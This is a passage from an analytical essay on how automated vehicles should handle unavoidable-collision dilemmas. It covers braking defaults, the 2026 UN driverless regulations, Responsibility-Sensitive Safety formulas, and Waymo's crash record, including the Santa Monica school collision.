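Hölzer's main argument is that the results of a swerve are too uncertain. The German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics comes with a duty to avoid and reduce harm, and he reasons that a swerve can satisfy this duty only if its results are foreseeable enough. The system would have to estimate the extra risk of changing direction and judge whether it is acceptable. Other road users, including some the sensors haven't detected, may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He concludes that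 until engineers can manage these uncertainties, the car should brake.

He applies this to level 3 and level 4 alike, since asking a human to take over moments before a collision is useless.

The argument is convincing for the child and the cyclist. Braking removes most of the car's energy, and it helps even if the software has wrongly predicted what the cyclist will do. But uncertainty about a swerve is a reason to leave a margin for error, and sometimes the swerve is better by more than that margin. If braking leaves a risk of 0.30, and the planner's estimate for any swerve could be too low by up to 0.10, then a swerve with an estimated risk below 0.20 is still safer than braking.

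- Swerving into a lane that looks empty has an estimated risk of 0.05. The true figure could be 0.15, which is still only half the risk of braking.
- Swerving towards the cyclist has an estimated risk of 0.25. The true figure could be 0.35, so braking may be safer.

A sensible car would swerve in the first case and brake in the second. Hölzer calls braking a default, which leaves room for exceptions, and Regulation 157 seems to require some. Its general safety rules require the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another one. A car with the right sensors and an empty lane beside it would therefore break the rules if it braked and still hit a stationary vehicle. Braking also has uncertain results, as in Lin's example of a lorry close behind.

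Staying in the lane also determines who is harmed, which is a harder problem for Hölzer. A manufacturer that adopts his default knows in advance that it will be the person in front. Hölzer answers that most dilemmas would result from someone breaking the law, and that it is ethically questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger. This is reasonable for an adult who runs across a motorway. It is much weaker for a small child, and it doesn't apply to a motorcyclist whom another driver has just knocked into the lane.

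Hölzer also claims that his default fits the rules that Paulo and Kirchmair propose, since they call risk reduction their overarching principle. But another of their rules is to save the greatest number. If three people are in front of the car and one is to the side, braking in a straight line may save the one instead of the three. He could reply that present systems can't always tell how many people are involved, as he points out elsewhere. That is a good reason not to program cars to count people now, but it will weaken as sensors improve.

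Braking by default, and swerving only when the escape route is clearly empty, still looks like the best of the simple policies. Engineers can test it, other road users can predict it, and it relies little on the software's judgement about people. But it leaves whoever is already in front of the car at risk, and Hölzer's technical argument doesn't show that this is fair.

### The global rules of June 2026

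UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with shared technical content. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains why there are two:

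- UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It is binding on the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

Both cover level 3 and above, and they aren't limited to motorways. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected the new regulation to enter into force sooner, in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly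 not copy the global text into its own regulations, but expects it to influence American regulators (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*).

The new rules work very differently from Regulation 157. In March, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on three other tools, according to meeting reports reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

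The most important tool is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. For the street in the earlier example, a manufacturer might claim that its car is no more likely than a careful driver to hit a child who steps out. It might argue that the car slows to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles and brakes within 0.2 seconds. The evidence would come from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The authority can challenge any part of the case, including whether the simulated children behave like real ones.

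The second tool is a safety management system, which the manufacturer uses to find and fix hazards from design until the vehicle leaves service. Auditors check the system regularly. The third is monitoring, under which manufacturers must track how their vehicles perform on the road, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.

Monitoring has to use near misses because serious crashes are rare. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such warning signs (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The researchers used American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. When a random crash was paired with a random stretch of normal driving, following distance correctly identified the crash 88.3% of the time and time to collision 83.2%, compared with 50%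 for guessing. A regulator could therefore notice that a fleet was driving too close to others before anyone died, but these measurements don't show how the cars would choose between two people.

A safety case suits a technology that changes quickly, since regulators don't have to write a new test for every new design, but it gives a company a lot of influence over the standard by which it is judged. According to a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching method of assessment, and some methods of assessment have no matching requirement. Japan has asked for a review of how the rules apply to cars driven by a single neural network, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the network's decision or find the cause of a crash. The manufacturer of such a car may have good statistical evidence that it is safe but be unable to explain why it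 swerved.

### Whose harm counts?

The January 2026 draft of the global rules contained two sentences that bear directly on dilemmas. The first, as Sidley reports, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS means automated driving system). The second is that if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. The final text probably keeps both, because the changes made to Regulation 185 between April and June were mostly corrections to numbering and punctuation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The other changes concerned data recording and what the car does when it can't continue its trip.

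Together, the two sentences would make the car brake for the child. If the car swerved into the cyclist, its driving would cause a collision, which the first sentence forbids. If it stayed in its lane, the child's step into the road would arguably be the cause, and the second sentence would then require the car to make the collision as mild as possible. Regulation 157 leads to the same result, also without the car comparing the two people.

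How the rules apply then depends on what it means to "cause" a collision. If a car hit someone while passing a school at 50 km/h at going-home time, many people would say its speed was also a cause. SAE's *ADS: Clarification on crash causation* (2026), a proposal from May, dealt with crashes during a manufacturer's road tests or the tests that confirm its results. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of each crash and, if the system had played a role, show how it had fixed the problem. For crashes after approval, the proposal pointed to the monitoring process and the law of the country where the crash happened, so the same crash could be attributed to the car in one country but not in another. Another proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would have removed "collision" from the examples of failures to meet the requirements, because some collisions are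 unavoidable, such as those with people who appear suddenly.

The second sentence refers to the severity of a collision, not harm to a person. The distinction matters only when there is more than one possible victim. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill and it can only steer towards one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The car would cause either crash, so the first sentence doesn't help it choose. If "severity" means impact speed, the two options may be equal. If it means injury, the car should aim at the rider with the helmet, which is the result Lin objected to. It is unclear from the second sentence which meaning applies, or whether two moderate injuries are worse than one grave one.

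The standard for acceptable risk leaves a similar gap. Under the new rules, a vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in a city kill ten car occupants and ten pedestrians a year, and that automated cars would kill two occupants and fourteen pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 16, but pedestrians would be in more danger. The European regulation partly addresses this by separately forbidding cars to prioritize the lives of people inside over those of people outside. But pedestrians could also be worse off for other reasons, such as sensors that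 detect them poorly in the dark. Regulators could catch this by requiring manufacturers to report injuries separately for each kind of road user and comparing each figure with the one for human drivers.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

British lawmakers also had to decide how safe automated vehicles should be. The Scottish Law Commission, which reviewed the law with its counterpart for England and Wales, considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault for an accident, or safer than the average driver.

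The average driver is the easiest standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers cause ten serious crashes per hundred million kilometres on average, but careful and sober ones cause six. An automated fleet that causes eight is safer than the average driver and more dangerous than the careful one. The careful-driver standard is stricter about fault, but a car could meet it and still often get into crashes for which other people were to blame.

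Some people the Commission consulted thought all three standards were too low. Respondents also raised the question of whether risk is distributed fairly, which is the problem with the pedestrians in the invented city, and the need for a measurable standard.

In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament required the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025 the government began gathering evidence on what the principles should contain. The standard is close to that of the UN rules, and it has the advantage that courts have long experience of judging whether a person drove carefully and competently.

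That experience is of little use once a dilemma has begun, because careful drivers don't agree on how to choose between the child and the cyclist, and most of them would not make a choice in 1.1 seconds. The standard is much more useful for judging how the car drives in the minute before. A careful driver who sees children on the pavement slows down and gives them room, and a regulator can check whether an automated car does the same.

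## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the distances that prevent dilemmas

A regulator who wants cars to drive like a careful human has to define "careful" in terms that software can follow. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how much room a car should keep and what it should do when it has too little. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS. The paper came from Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers. RSS expresses risk minimisation mathematically, with no term for anyone's age or worth or the number of people at risk.

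The researchers started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted a formal model partly because they thought road testing could never provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. At an average of 30 mph, a test fleet would need to drive 30 million miles to show that it was as safe, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. It would have to drive those miles again after any change to the planning software.

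Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to produce a car that never causes a crash and makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop other cars from hitting it, and it could avoid that position only by staying parked.

### Five rules

RSS turns five rules of common sense into mathematics:

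- Don't hit someone from behind. The car keeps a gap that is long enough even if the vehicle ahead brakes hard.
- Don't cut in recklessly. Cars side by side keep enough room that they won't touch if both drift inwards for a moment and then correct.
- Right of way is given, not taken. A green light doesn't entitle the car to hit a vehicle that is stuck in the junction.
- Be careful where visibility is limited. The car allows for road users it can't see, within reasonable limits on how fast they might be moving.
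- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must. The car may even break a traffic law to do so, for example by crossing a solid line.

The rule on cutting in has its own formula for the sideways gap between cars. Suppose each of two cars might accelerate towards the other at 1 m/s² for half a second, then slow its sideways motion to zero at the same rate. Each drifts 0.25 m, so they need half a metre between them plus a small margin for ordinary wobble.

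Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required action, called the proper response, depends on how they became too close. A driver who drifts towards a car in the next lane must stop drifting, and a driver who comes up too fast behind another car must brake. Anyone who fails to respond this way is responsible for the crash that follows.

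In the case of the child and the cyclist, RSS makes the car brake. It permits an evasive manoeuvre only if the car still makes the proper response to everyone else, and a swerve would leave the cyclist too little room. If the lane were empty and swerving would save the child, the car would have to swerve. The UN rules lead to much the same behaviour.

### The safe following distance

The formula for the gap behind another car is

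d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

- d_min is the smallest safe gap, from the front of the following car to the rear of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the gap is zero.
- v_r is the speed of the following (rear) car and v_f the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time, which passes before the following car starts to brake.
- a is the most that the following car might accelerate during the response time.
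- b_min is the weakest braking that the following car will apply after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front.

The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop in the worst case. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which the following car can also use.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s). The front car might brake at 8 m/s². The following car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and will then brake at 4 m/s² or more.

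- Distance covered during the response time: (13.89 × 0.5) + (½ × 2 × 0.5²) = 7.2 m.
- Speed at the end of it: 13.89 + (0.5 × 2) = 14.89 m/s.
- Distance the following car then needs to stop: 14.89² ÷ (2 × 4) = 27.7 m.
- Distance the front car needs to stop: 13.89² ÷ (2 × 8) = 12.1 m.
- Safe gap: 7.2 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 m, or about 23 m.

If the following car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², its stopping distance after the response time falls to 18.5 m and the safe gap to about 14 m. Both gaps are shorter than the 28 m given at this speed by the two-second rule taught in driving schools.

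The formula accounts for events that haven't happened yet, which emergency braking systems don't do. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019) describe a car travelling at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. An emergency system that acts two seconds before a predicted collision would do nothing until the gap had shrunk to 2 cm, because the cars are closing at only 1 cm per second. With the stronger brakes from the example, RSS would require a gap of about 9 m. The researchers proposed adding an RSS check to ordinary cars, so that they would brake gently and early when the human driver got too close.

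### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the distance rule won't hit the car in front. The proof uses induction to show that each safe period leads to another. The cars can't collide while the gap is larger than d_min, because the gap would have to shrink first. When it shrinks to d_min, the following car still has just enough room to respond and brake. It brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument then applies to the next period.

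The software therefore only needs to check the current gap, not predict the next ten seconds of traffic. It checks each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest result. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a KeYmaera X version of the proof for the lengthwise direction. KeYmaera X is a program that checks proofs about moving machines.

A second result covers everybody on the road. If all road users follow the rules, no collisions happen at all, an outcome the researchers call "utopia". Both results depend on assumptions:

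- The car in front never brakes harder than b_max and doesn't roll backwards.
- The following car responds within ρ and then brakes at b_min or more.
- The sensors detect what is there, and the brakes and software work.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, points out that nobody can ensure future safety without making assumptions about what other vehicles will do.

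Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, looked for ways the assumptions fail and found many, although Intel funded the research and employed Weast. Brakes overheat, tyres wear, and the car in front may be on a cleared strip of road while the follower is on ice. The front car could also hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. At 90 km/h, a follower that can brake at 0.6 g needs a gap of about 40 m behind a car that can brake at 1 g. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, it needs almost 700 m.

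Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original analysis did not cover, in which the following car has better brakes than the vehicle ahead. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² is following a lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², with the other numbers as before. The car needs less distance to stop than the lorry, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the lorry is already slowing down while the car is still responding, and the car needs a gap of about 1.9 m to avoid hitting it partway through the stop. They added a correction for this.

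Sensor errors are a bigger problem because no correction to the formula can fix them. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead can't reliably keep its distance from it. The proof covers driving decisions, but a decision that is correct given what the car detects may be unsafe on the actual road.

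### The speed at which the dilemma disappears

The dilemma with the child and the cyclist disappears if the car is travelling at about 44 km/h or less. At that speed (v), its stopping distance equals the 12 m available:

0.2v + v² ÷ (2 × 8) = 12

The solution is 12.35 m/s, or about 44 km/h. A car that planned with the cautious RSS values would have to go slower still, because it would allow for a half-second response, some acceleration during that time and weaker brakes. For a child treated as a stationary obstacle, the formula gives a top speed of about 31 km/h with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², and 26 km/h with 4 m/s².

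But RSS doesn't always require the car to slow down for a child on the pavement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this depend on who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have it, and cars must be cautious around them. On some other roads with a pavement, cars have priority and don't have to allow for someone suddenly running out. If a pedestrian does so when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible. On a road classified this way, a car could therefore follow RSS, pass the child at 50 km/h and still face the dilemma.

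Hidden children raise the same problem. RSS requires the car to allow for people behind parked vehicles, but lets it assume that they won't do anything unreasonable, such as darting out. Koopman and colleagues explain that some such assumption is necessary because there would be "gridlock 24 hours a day" if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to jump out. They suggest adjusting the settings to the context. The car would assume few children in the middle of the night and more when some are playing nearby, and it would slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street.

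They also suggest that new fleets could start out driving below 20 km/h in many situations. With the brakes in the example, a car at 20 km/h stops in about 3 m, so only a child who stepped out closer than that would be in danger. Few passengers would put up with that speed on an ordinary street for long.

### IEEE 2846 and current uses

In April 2022, IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022). The work began from RSS, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, but companies other than Mobileye took part. By June 2022, the working group's acting chair came from Waymo and its secretary from Uber, IEEE reported.

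For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account, such as that the car in front might brake. A company can use RSS or any other model that accounts for them. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how to find suitable values for these assumptions, but the developer still has to choose b_max. A 2025 amendment adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. The standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE warns that following it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

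RSS itself is also in use. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) describes it as the basis of the company's driving policy for its cars. If that is still true, RSS will soon affect many more people, since Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA uses Mobileye's self-driving technology (InsideEVs, *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*) and Mobileye plans to start its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry standard from 2019 uses RSS to define safe distance and proper response. Baidu built an open-source version of RSS into its Apollo driving platform the same year.

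Engineers can also use RSS to supervise other software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex controller drives the car until an RSS condition fails. A simple controller then takes over, carries out the proper response, and hands back control when the car is comfortably safe again. This design suits the large learned models that now drive many cars, because engineers can prove properties of the simple controller even if they can't explain the complex one.

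Researchers also use RSS as a measuring tool. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate test scenes in which a crash is physically avoidable but the car's software fails to avoid it. The standard distances were too cautious for that purpose, so the researchers replaced them with the car's physical limits. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car.

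### Is it "math not morals"?

In November 2017 Mobileye's chief executive answered critics of the model in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017), where one of the headings is "Math Not Morals". RSS avoids ranking people, but it still contains moral judgements.

Some of the value judgments in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are in its parameters. In the earlier example, the safe gap was 23 m or 14 m, depending on how hard the following car could be relied on to brake. If every car is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane at 50 km/h carries about 1,800 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,800 with the shorter one. But if a car keeps the 14 m gap and can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the car in front at about 31 km/h when that car makes an emergency stop. Whoever sets the braking parameter has to decide how many such crashes to accept for an extra thousand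 cars an hour.

Mobileye doesn't deny this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the parameters trade soundness against usefulness and that regulation should set them. A car that assumed the vehicle ahead could stop instantly would rarely be wrong, but traffic couldn't flow normally. Mobileye compares the settings to speed limits, which also differ from place to place. The comparison is a good one because setting a speed limit is also a political decision about acceptable danger. RSS has the advantage of putting that decision into a few numbers the public can see, unlike the weights inside a neural network.

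Defining responsibility also involves a judgement. Mobileye believes a car following the five rules "will never cause an accident". That is partly true by definition, because under RSS whoever broke the rules is responsible. If a child runs onto a crossing against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible. The rules are the same for a five-year-old as for an adult, but many people would expect a driver who saw a small child at the kerb to slow down whatever the colour of the light.

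Under the definition, a crash can also be nobody's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car behind it, which had kept a safe distance, can't swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The second driver was entitled to assume that the first was driving properly, and the first wasn't involved in the collision.

Shashua replied that a critic would need to find a crash in which RSS assigns blame differently from common sense. Mobileye had checked 37 types of crash, which covered 99.4% of six million American crashes, and every type fitted the model. He also denied that RSS was a way to escape liability, since it never lets a car cause a collision just because it has the right of way. This is a fair answer to the charge that RSS protects only manufacturers, but it doesn't make the model neutral. Common sense about blame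 is itself a moral view, and people may not share it in the case of the child at the red light.

RSS offers the least guidance once a collision is unavoidable. Suppose two people have stepped into the road, one on the left and one on the right, and the car can't stop or get around both. No evasive manoeuvre is legal, and RSS has no rule for choosing between the two people. It also doesn't require the car to brake as hard as it can. The proper response is to brake at b_min or more, and the rule on avoiding crashes requires more only if that would prevent the crash. In the example with the child, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² would raise the impact speed from 24 to about 39 km/h. A real car would presumably brake fully, but its engineers would have to get that requirement from another source, such as the UN requirement to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

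Shashua defends the rule that a car may not cause one crash to avoid a more severe one. He argues that severity is subjective and that the car may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the vehicle it chooses to hit. If society wanted to allow such exchanges, he adds, RSS could do so through "blame transitivity", which would make whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it. Mobileye chose to leave this out. The uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but forbidding the exchange is still a moral choice. The rule would forbid a car to scrape the side of an occupied lorry at low speed, even to avoid killing a pedestrian.

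Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on the problem with Ford, raises a broader objection in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He points out that even if RSS may not handle dilemmas explicitly, the car will still do something when it faces one, so it is fair to ask what. His answer also starts from the duty of care. He argues that the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting the person who created the danger, without involving anyone else.

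Gerdes would therefore also have the car brake for the child and leave the cyclist alone. Unlike Shashua, he openly presents this as an ethical position, based on what road users already owe one another. This position works when one person has created the danger and the others are bystanders, but it doesn't help the car choose between the two people in the road if both stepped out together, or if neither did anything wrong and the car's brakes have failed.

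## Waymo and why companies avoid dilemmas

Companies that build self-driving cars seldom discuss which of two people a car should hit. When asked, they usually reply that the car will brake, or that a well-driven car won't get into that position. So they say they practise risk minimisation. Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars mostly do drive that way, but nobody outside a company can see what its software would do in a dilemma.

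### What companies have said

In August 2016, when Waymo was still a Google project, The Guardian quoted Andrew Chatham, one of the project's principal engineers, on trolley problems. Chatham said the cars had never had to pick between a baby's pushchair and a grandmother. He thought a car in that position would usually have made a mistake a few seconds earlier, so the way to save lives was to prevent that mistake. If the situation arose anyway, he said, the answer was "almost always" to slam on the brakes, because the software has the highest confidence in what it detects directly in front of the car and can control braking more precisely than a swerve. He accepted that an extreme case might need a different answer.

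Two months later Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine Car and Driver that if a car can be certain of saving one person, it should save that person, and that this means the one inside. He argued that sacrificing the passenger would not guarantee the safety of the people outside. He also said that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations. Newspapers reported that Mercedes cars would run people over to protect their owners. Daimler, the parent company at the time, replied that the magazine had misquoted him, that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that neither programmers nor cars were entitled to weigh human lives.

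Chatham and von Hugo both wanted to prevent the dilemma and preferred the action whose result they could predict. Von Hugo drew criticism because he also said who would benefit.

Waymo's recent statements avoid the dilemma. Waymo (2025) describes its driving system as always alert and says that it obeys speed limits and that the company releases new software only after deciding that it poses no unreasonable risk. Its cars are also cautious in uncertain situations. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut in December 2025 that put out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymos treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, and some stopped and requested confirmation from a remote team. The requests came in faster than the team could answer, so stationary cars blocked some junctions. But the fleet crossed more than 7,000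 dark junctions without a crash.

That caution has gaps, even in plain cases of defensive driving such as stopping for a school bus. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query checks whether an earlier recall fixed the problem.

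David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, considers the trolley problem a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an August article on a French motoring site. He argues that, in theory, a self-driving car could never be in a situation where it can't prevent the crash. The site's own summary adds "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

The doubt is justified, because a Waymo had hit a child seven months earlier. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* also describes a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that skidded to a stop after its front left wheel came off in May 2025. If two people had been standing in different parts of its path, careful driving would not have helped them. Twohig's headline claim, that cars will never choose who dies, is easier to defend if choosing means comparing people's worth. But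 the car's makers will still have influenced which path it takes.

Outsiders can't check how a company's software weighs the risks to different people. Waymo lets researchers use the code for its model of a human driver, but neither it nor its competitors publish the cost functions or training rewards of the software that drives their cars. A company could give its passengers' risk double weight and still truthfully say that its cars drive carefully and nearly always brake. For most companies, outsiders can't check the claim of careful driving either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies don't, so nobody can calculate the others' crash rates. The claim that the whole industry minimises risk therefore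 rests on companies' own statements and Waymo's results.

### Tests against an attentive driver

Before releasing software, Waymo compares it with a computer model of a good human driver. The Robot Report describes an older model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who, unlike many real drivers, is never drunk and never looks at a phone.

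Waymo's engineers simulate a dangerous scene, often a reconstruction of a real crash, with a model driver. The model assumes that other people will carry on as they are. When something contradicts that, such as a car edging out of a side road, a measure of "surprise" rises until the model driver reacts. The engineers then put the Waymo software in the same scene and compare whether each crashes, and how hard. In results Waymo published in 2022 for reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the Waymo software avoided 75%.

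In June 2026 Waymo introduced a fuller model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with researchers at TU Delft. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also predicts whether the person would brake, swerve or do both (Waymo, 2026). ReD continually updates its estimates of what other road users intend. It doesn't need a human to annotate each scene, so engineers could run it on thousands of scenes.

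The results of these tests depend heavily on where the scene starts. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of the Waymo software in reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes staying out of a dangerous situation (conflict avoidance) from responding well once in one (collision avoidance). It measures the second. But minimising risk depends mostly on the first, and a car could be excellent at emergency braking because it drives in a way that often makes emergency braking necessary.

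### The record over 271 million miles

Crash rates on real roads reflect both abilities. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some of the counts are calculated from the company's percentages.

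| Crashes involving | Average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them to match the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of those are never reported to the police.

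These results are very good, but the comparison has limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. It measures the cars against all human drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody records how many miles attentive and sober people drive. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Three serious crashes is also a small number. If chance could have made it anything from one to nine, the true reduction is between about 85% and 98%, which is still large.

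Independent researchers found a smaller benefit for crashes in general. IIHS looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers overall, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

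Waymo's fleet hasn't reduced injuries overall by putting pedestrians in more danger, since people outside the car have benefited about as much as anybody. Compared with the human average, crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself are down 95%, while crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are down 82%. The gap probably reflects the types of crashes involved, rather than the car protecting its own passengers first. Of the 80 or so airbag crashes, 34 were rear-end collisions, in which the airbags usually go off in the vehicle behind. Crash totals can reveal a crude bias, but they can't show how the software would settle a close choice between two people.

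### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, just after dropping off a passenger at an elementary school. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published its preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had turned into 24th Street and was driving north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it and hurried across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

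In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the car would have had more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph (14² ÷ 6² ≈ 5.4).

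That difference comes from a very short time. Assume that both the car and the human brake at 8 m/s².

- Distance needed to slow from 17 to 6 mph: 3.2 m.
- Distance needed to slow from 17 to 14 mph: 1.2 m.
- The human therefore starts braking 2 m later, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second.

Few people could react as quickly as the car did, and the girl was much better off for it. But in Waymo's comparison, the human driver is already doing 17 mph beside a queue of cars outside a school. Philip Koopman, who has written about the gaps in RSS, told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school run beforehand or taken another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that calling a crash unavoidable can be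 unconvincing once one considers how a careful driver would have responded to the risk there.

The published speeds allow an estimate of how slowly the car would have had to travel to stop in time. Steady braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, in this case 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped a car travelling at √253, or 15.9 mph. The limit where the girl crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone beside the school had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. By this estimate, a car that had kept to 15 mph for another 12 m would have stopped before reaching her. The lower speed might also have given her time to get clear, because she came from the car's left and was nearly across when its right side struck her.

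A reasonable defence of the car's speed is that it was well below the limit, and that many people drive past schools faster than they should. Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco initiative on self-driving cars, made this point in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, and added that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. This is a good defence if the car is compared with an average driver, but a weaker one if it is compared with the careful and competent driver whom regulators increasingly use as the standard.

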